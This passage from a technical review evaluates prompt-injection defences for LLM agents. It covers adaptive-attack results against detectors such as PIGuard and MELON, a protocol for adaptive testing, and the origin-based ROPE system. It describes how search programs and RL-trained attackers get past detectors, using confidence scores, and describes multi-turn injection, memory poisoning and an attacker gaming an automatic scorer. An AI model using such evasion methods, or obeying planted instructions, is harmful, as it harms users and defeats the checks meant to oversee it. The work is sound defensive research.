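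The two attackers differed only in how they learned from rare successes. With ordinary GRPO, the attacker soon writes almost nothing but the few texts that happened to work. PISmith's training keeps its output varied while successes are rare, and gives each success extra weight. Over all 13 test sets, the single-try success rate against Meta-SecAlign-8B was 5% with ordinary GRPO, so a test using only that attacker would have made the model look nearly secure. The rate was 48% with RL-Hammer and 87% with PISmith, and it reached 99% when Yin and colleagues trained PISmith on more varied examples.

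### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The broadest adaptive evaluation here is by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten to stop injection. The researchers picked the method they thought most likely to work against each defence, so the results aren't suitable for ranking the defences.

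For injection into agents, they used a search program on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The program keeps a pool of candidate texts, has a language model rewrite the promising ones, and scores each new version by running the agent. It could query the defended agent up to 800 times per scenario. When the defence was a detector, the program also received the detector's verdict and confidence score. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

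| Detector | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

The first four detectors classify text. MELON instead runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call anyway. The medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded.

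PIGuard and MELON appear to protect every scenario against the fixed attack, which uses a single template supplied with AgentDojo. The search lowers the upper bound on the share of scenarios protected from 100% to 29% for PIGuard and 11% for MELON. Even these figures overstate the detectors' protection, because an attack can also fail when the agent reads it and ignores it. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the search succeeded 75% of the time both with PromptGuard and with no defence, so there is no sign that PromptGuard provided any protection. PIGuard reduced the success rate to 49%.

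The last column shows how the detectors affected the agent's ordinary tasks. PIGuard was the hardest of the five to get past, but the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Robust recall must be measured at a fixed false-positive rate, and these detectors clearly had very different rates. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep even the modest resistance they showed if tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate.

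They also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both the competitors and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. Much of this gap arises because many people attempted each scenario, while the search ran once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search.

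### PISmith and the price of robustness

PISmith had less information than the search program did. It saw only the defended model's output, with no confidence scores. Yin and colleagues tested seven defences with it on 13 sets of tasks in which a model answers questions, summarizes documents or completes code. The target was Qwen3-4B, a small model. In the table, the fixed attack combines several well-known handwritten tricks, and the three defences are the detectors among the seven:

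| Detector | Task accuracy without an attack | Success of a fixed attack | PISmith, single try | PISmith, ten tries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 74% | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 82% | 92% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 25% | 89% | 96% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 52% | 63% |

DataSentinel, which was trained with adaptive attackers in mind, resisted attacks best but also reduced accuracy the most. DataFilter, a prevention method that deletes suspicious passages, performed similarly, with 63% accuracy and a 71% success rate for PISmith within ten tries. Three simpler methods, such as repeating the user's instruction after the document, barely reduced accuracy but stopped almost no attacks.

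Yin and colleagues conclude that current defences can't be both useful and robust. Their results are consistent with this, but they tested only seven defences on one small model, which isn't enough to establish it in general. They also report each detector at only one threshold. A fairer comparison would first set all the detectors to the same false-positive rate.

How much a detector reduces performance also depends on the application. PIGuard lowered accuracy by 2 points on Yin and colleagues' documents, but it lowered the task completion rate by 35 points on AgentDojo with Gemini. This agrees with Liu's finding that some detectors raise far more false alarms on tool outputs than on ordinary text.

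### A protocol for adaptive tests

A useful adaptive test has to state its conditions as precisely as its result. For the code-word detector, they might look like this:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.1% of harmless conversations, with the threshold fixed before the attack |
| What the attacker knows | The detector's design and training data, without its weights |
| What the attacker sees | Whether the detector ended the conversation, without a score |
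| Budget | 200 conversations of up to ten turns per scenario, from five accounts |
| Retraining | The attacker trains again after every change to the detector |
| Success | No alarm before the leak, and the assistant reveals the word |
| Attackers | A search program, a trained attacker model and 20 people |

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, because such details tend to leak. Nasr and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps an attacker against MELON, with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent. Their search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with a full description, so secrecy added fairly little protection in this case. Developers should test a detector both with and without giving the attacker a description of it, since the difference shows how much of the protection depends on secrecy.

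An attacker whose message is blocked learns that it was too obvious. Silently alerting a moderator withholds this information but doesn't stop the attack. Seeing the detector's confidence score helps the attacker much more than seeing a block, because the score shows whether a failed version was an improvement. Few products reveal such scores, so testers who give them to the attacker should disclose it.

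**Budget.** MT-JailBench showed that the ranking of attacks depends on the budget and the judge. For multi-turn attacks, the developer needs separate limits on turns, conversations and accounts, because an attacker can abandon a conversation that has become suspicious and start another. A curve of success against the number of tries would be more informative than a single success rate at the full budget. It would show whether a lower limit would help and whether the attacker's success had levelled off. Nasr and colleagues found that most of their searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. They expect that several fresh starts would have achieved more than a longer search, because results varied widely between runs.

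An attacker needs retraining whenever the detector changes, because attacks on last month's detector are only a fixed test of this month's. It also needs enough practice on varied material. When trained only on AgentDojo's office tasks, PISmith succeeded against GPT-5-nano within ten tries in 38% of cases. After Yin and colleagues added tasks from AgentDyn to the training data, the rate against the same target was 75%. In their test of PIPETTE, He and colleagues allowed about 250 rewrites per task. That test was adaptive, but its search programs started afresh on each task and were not trained against the defence.

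An attack counts as successful only if it reaches its goal before the detector raises an alarm. This excludes attacks that pass the detector because they have become harmless. Automatic scoring also needs checking. One of Nasr and colleagues' attackers earned high scores by repeating a phrase until the target echoed it, and they reviewed all their successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases. Running the same attackers with the detector switched off shows how much of the resistance comes from the agent itself.

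The developer should test the detector against several attackers and report the lowest recall that any of them forced, rather than the average, because each attacker gives only an upper bound on the detector's worst-case recall. Averages over people are especially misleading. In the competition, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash on one task without a detector, and 23.8% succeeded on the same task with PromptGuard in front of it. The filter is unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how often they resubmitted something that already worked.

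### Do real attackers have fewer tries and less access?

A developer whose detector fails such a test can object that it was unfair because real attackers don't get 800 queries per target or see confidence scores, and a service can close their accounts. Robust recall depends on the query budget, so a detector could fail at 800 queries and still be good enough at ten.

The query counts weaken this argument. With Protect AI guarding Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded in 90% of scenarios, and half of those successes took no more than about 30 queries. A limit of 30 queries would still have let it succeed in roughly 45% of scenarios. With PIGuard guarding GPT-5 Mini, a limit of 82 would have let it succeed in about 24%. Limits low enough to stop most of these attacks would also affect some legitimate users, and an attacker with ten accounts gets ten times as many queries.

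The argument about access is stronger, at least when applied to the search program, which could see the detectors' scores. But the people in the competition succeeded in every shared scenario without knowing which model they were attacking or whether a defence was running. They could, however, watch the agent's reasoning and actions, which most outsiders can't. PISmith couldn't see any scores or reasoning.

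An attacker can also practise privately on an open detector and an open model. PISmith used 15,000 queries to train against Meta-SecAlign-8B, but a real service would see only the finished attack. Against PIGuard, PISmith's success rate on a single try was 82%. Limiting the number of tries doesn't stop an attack that works the first time. It also doesn't stop an attacker who finds one effective text from sending it to a thousand people, and a detector that always gives the same verdict on the same text will miss every copy.

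Practice helps an attacker less when it has to guess what the real system uses. In both tests of PIGuard, the attacker could practice against PIGuard itself. RL-Hammer's attacks sometimes carried over to another model and sometimes failed almost completely. A developer who keeps the detector private, retrains it often and gives attackers little feedback can therefore reasonably argue that real attacks succeed less often than a test with direct practice suggests. To measure the difference, the developer can have an attacker train on a substitute and then try the real detector a limited number of times. The argument doesn't apply to a well-known open detector, because attackers can practice on it directly.

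Multi-turn attacks make limits on the number of tries more effective in one respect. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues, each try was a single text, although the agent might then act over several steps. If each try is instead a conversation of ten messages, 800 tries take 8,000 messages, which gives a service many more chances to notice the account. But the attacker can also vary a conversation in far more ways than a single text, and these tests don't show which effect is larger. CrescendoX succeeded almost as often against a guardrail that follows the conversation as it did with no guardrail, with a difference of only a few points. This suggests that reading the conversation isn't enough on its own, though the test was of jailbreaks rather than prompt injection.

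A detector with a weak upper bound can still be useful. Nasr and colleagues themselves call detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. But because attacks are rare, such a detector must raise very few false alarms to be worth having.

### Limiting what the agent may do

Another response is to restrict what the agent can do instead of relying on recognizing attacks. If an agent can't send money to an account that only an attacker has mentioned, it matters less whether anything recognizes the attack. Some systems of this kind, such as CaMeL, settle the agent's plan before it reads any outside text. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out of their tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios, but warned that such systems suit only a limited range of tasks.

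Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, try to keep the protection without fixing the plan. ROPE, short for Routed Origin Policy Enforcement, controls where the important details of an action may come from:

1. Before anyone uses the agent, its developer lists every tool that changes something or sends data out, and marks the sensitive details, such as the recipient of a payment. Each gets a default rule about acceptable sources.
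2. When the user makes a request, a language model called the router adjusts the rules to fit it. The router reads the request and the user's account details, but no outside content.
3. As the agent works, ordinary software records where each piece of text came from.
4. Before a sensitive action runs, the software checks every sensitive detail against its rule. No language model takes part in this check.

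The strictest common rule accepts only values in the user's own request. Others also accept values from an authenticated source that the user named, or from protected fields in the user's own records. If f is the tool and xₚ is the value of a sensitive detail p, the call goes ahead only if

xₚ ∈ allowed(f, p) for every sensitive p

where allowed(f, p) contains the values that the rule accepts at that point in the task.

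Suppose the user asks the sandboxed assistant to summarize meeting notes and email the summary to Alice. An attacker has planted an instruction in the notes to email the code word to a stranger. The stranger's address appears only in the notes, which anyone could have edited, so ROPE refuses the call. It would do the same if the attacker split the instruction across five files.

Every rewording of an attack gives a detector another chance to make a mistake, but ROPE's decision on a given address doesn't depend on the wording around it. Ma and colleagues prove this, assuming that the platform reports the origin of each text correctly. They also prove that no value found only in untrusted text can pass a rule based on origin, with the added assumptions that the list of sensitive details is complete and that the user's records contain nothing planted. An attacker can still search for wordings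 that change what the agent attempts.

### ROPE on AgentLAB's long attacks

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on attacks that build up over several steps, from a benchmark that Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *AgentLAB*. It has 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments. One language model plans each attack, another writes the messages or planted texts and revises them in response to the agent, and a third judges the result. There are five kinds of attack:

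| Attack | Who attacks | Maximum turns | Success against GPT-4o | Success with a detector |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Intent hijacking: persuade the agent to do a harmful task | The user | 7 | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| Tool chaining: divide the task into harmless-looking actions | The user | 20 | 94.1% | 64.7% |
| Objective drifting: gradually change the agent's aim | Planted text | 15 | 79.2% | 13.3% |
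| Task injection: add a harmful task through linking steps | Planted text | 5 | 79.9% | 12.7% |
| Memory poisoning: plant false memories for later | Planted text | 12 | 63.3% | 31.6% |

The detector was Llama Guard for the first two attacks and a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier for the other three. The DeBERTa detector caught much of the task injection but was weaker against memory poisoning. For the five agents other than GPT-4o, it lowered the success rate of memory poisoning by only about 4 to 13 points.

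Jiang and colleagues also compared task injection with a one-step attack. Against GPT-5.1, the one-step attack succeeded 2.1% of the time and task injection 21.5%, but neither attack succeeded against Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Task injection also adapted to the agent, while the one-step attack used a fixed template, so the extra steps may not explain the whole increase.

ROPE faced only the task injection attacks, about 250 of them for each agent. None succeeded:

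| Agent | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ROPE | User tasks completed under attack, ROPE | Same, best other defence with no successful attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.0% | 0% | 40.9% | 31.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.7% | 0% | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.8% | 0% | 47.2% | 15.5% |

If the cases were independent, zero successes in 250 would put this attacker's true success rate below about 1.2%. But Ma and colleagues used cases AgentLAB had already released, apparently without rewriting them to target ROPE, so for ROPE this was close to a fixed test. MELON let through at most 0.4% of the same attacks, yet Nasr and colleagues' search got past it in 89% of scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a low rate on such a test can be weak evidence that a defense is robust.

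ROPE has better support than MELON because of the proofs and a separate adaptive test that Ma and colleagues ran on AgentDyn. An attack program called AutoDojo rewrote each injection over six rounds while ROPE was running, but this barely changed the attack's success rate. On Qwen3-235B, AutoDojo raised the success rate against DRIFT, which checks the agent's actions against an expected plan, from 7.1% to 28.5%. Several of the same researchers created AutoDojo, and six rounds is few compared with 800 queries, so an independent test with more attempts would be stronger evidence.

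### What ROPE can't stop

ROPE checks where details come from, and some harm doesn't depend on that. With ordinary fixed attacks on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, 51 succeeded against ROPE across all the agents tested. Ma and colleagues sorted them by cause:

- In 23 cases, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for a hotel that the attacker was promoting. No tool was involved.
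- In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient. In one, the user wanted an article summarized for a colleague, and the colleague also received a phishing link.
- In 7, the user had left a sensitive detail entirely to a source that the attacker could edit.

A detector could still be useful for the first two, since the text of a message is exactly what ROPE leaves unchecked.

The third cause also reduces task completion when nobody is attacking. If the user asks the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the account number appears only on the bill, ROPE refuses the payment because it can't distinguish the bill from a forged one. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks without a defence and 36.7% with ROPE. It completed only 18.3% with DRIFT and none with CaMeL. ROPE reduced the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%.

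These figures also depend on a strong router, Claude Opus 4.8. Attack success rose to between 1.6% and 5.8% with three cheaper models in its place, mainly because they relaxed rules they should have kept. A developer can forbid the router to relax any default rule. This reduced attack success to zero with every router, but the agent then completed only 15% to 18% of tasks with the cheaper ones.

The other four AgentLAB attacks have not been tested against ROPE. Objective drifting might work, because an attacker can steer the agent towards a bad choice among values that the rules accept. In intent hijacking and tool chaining, the attacker is the user, whose request ROPE trusts by design. Limits based on origin therefore don't stop these two attacks, and the developer has to rely on the agent's own refusals, fixed restrictions such as a cap on payments, or a detector that reads the conversation.
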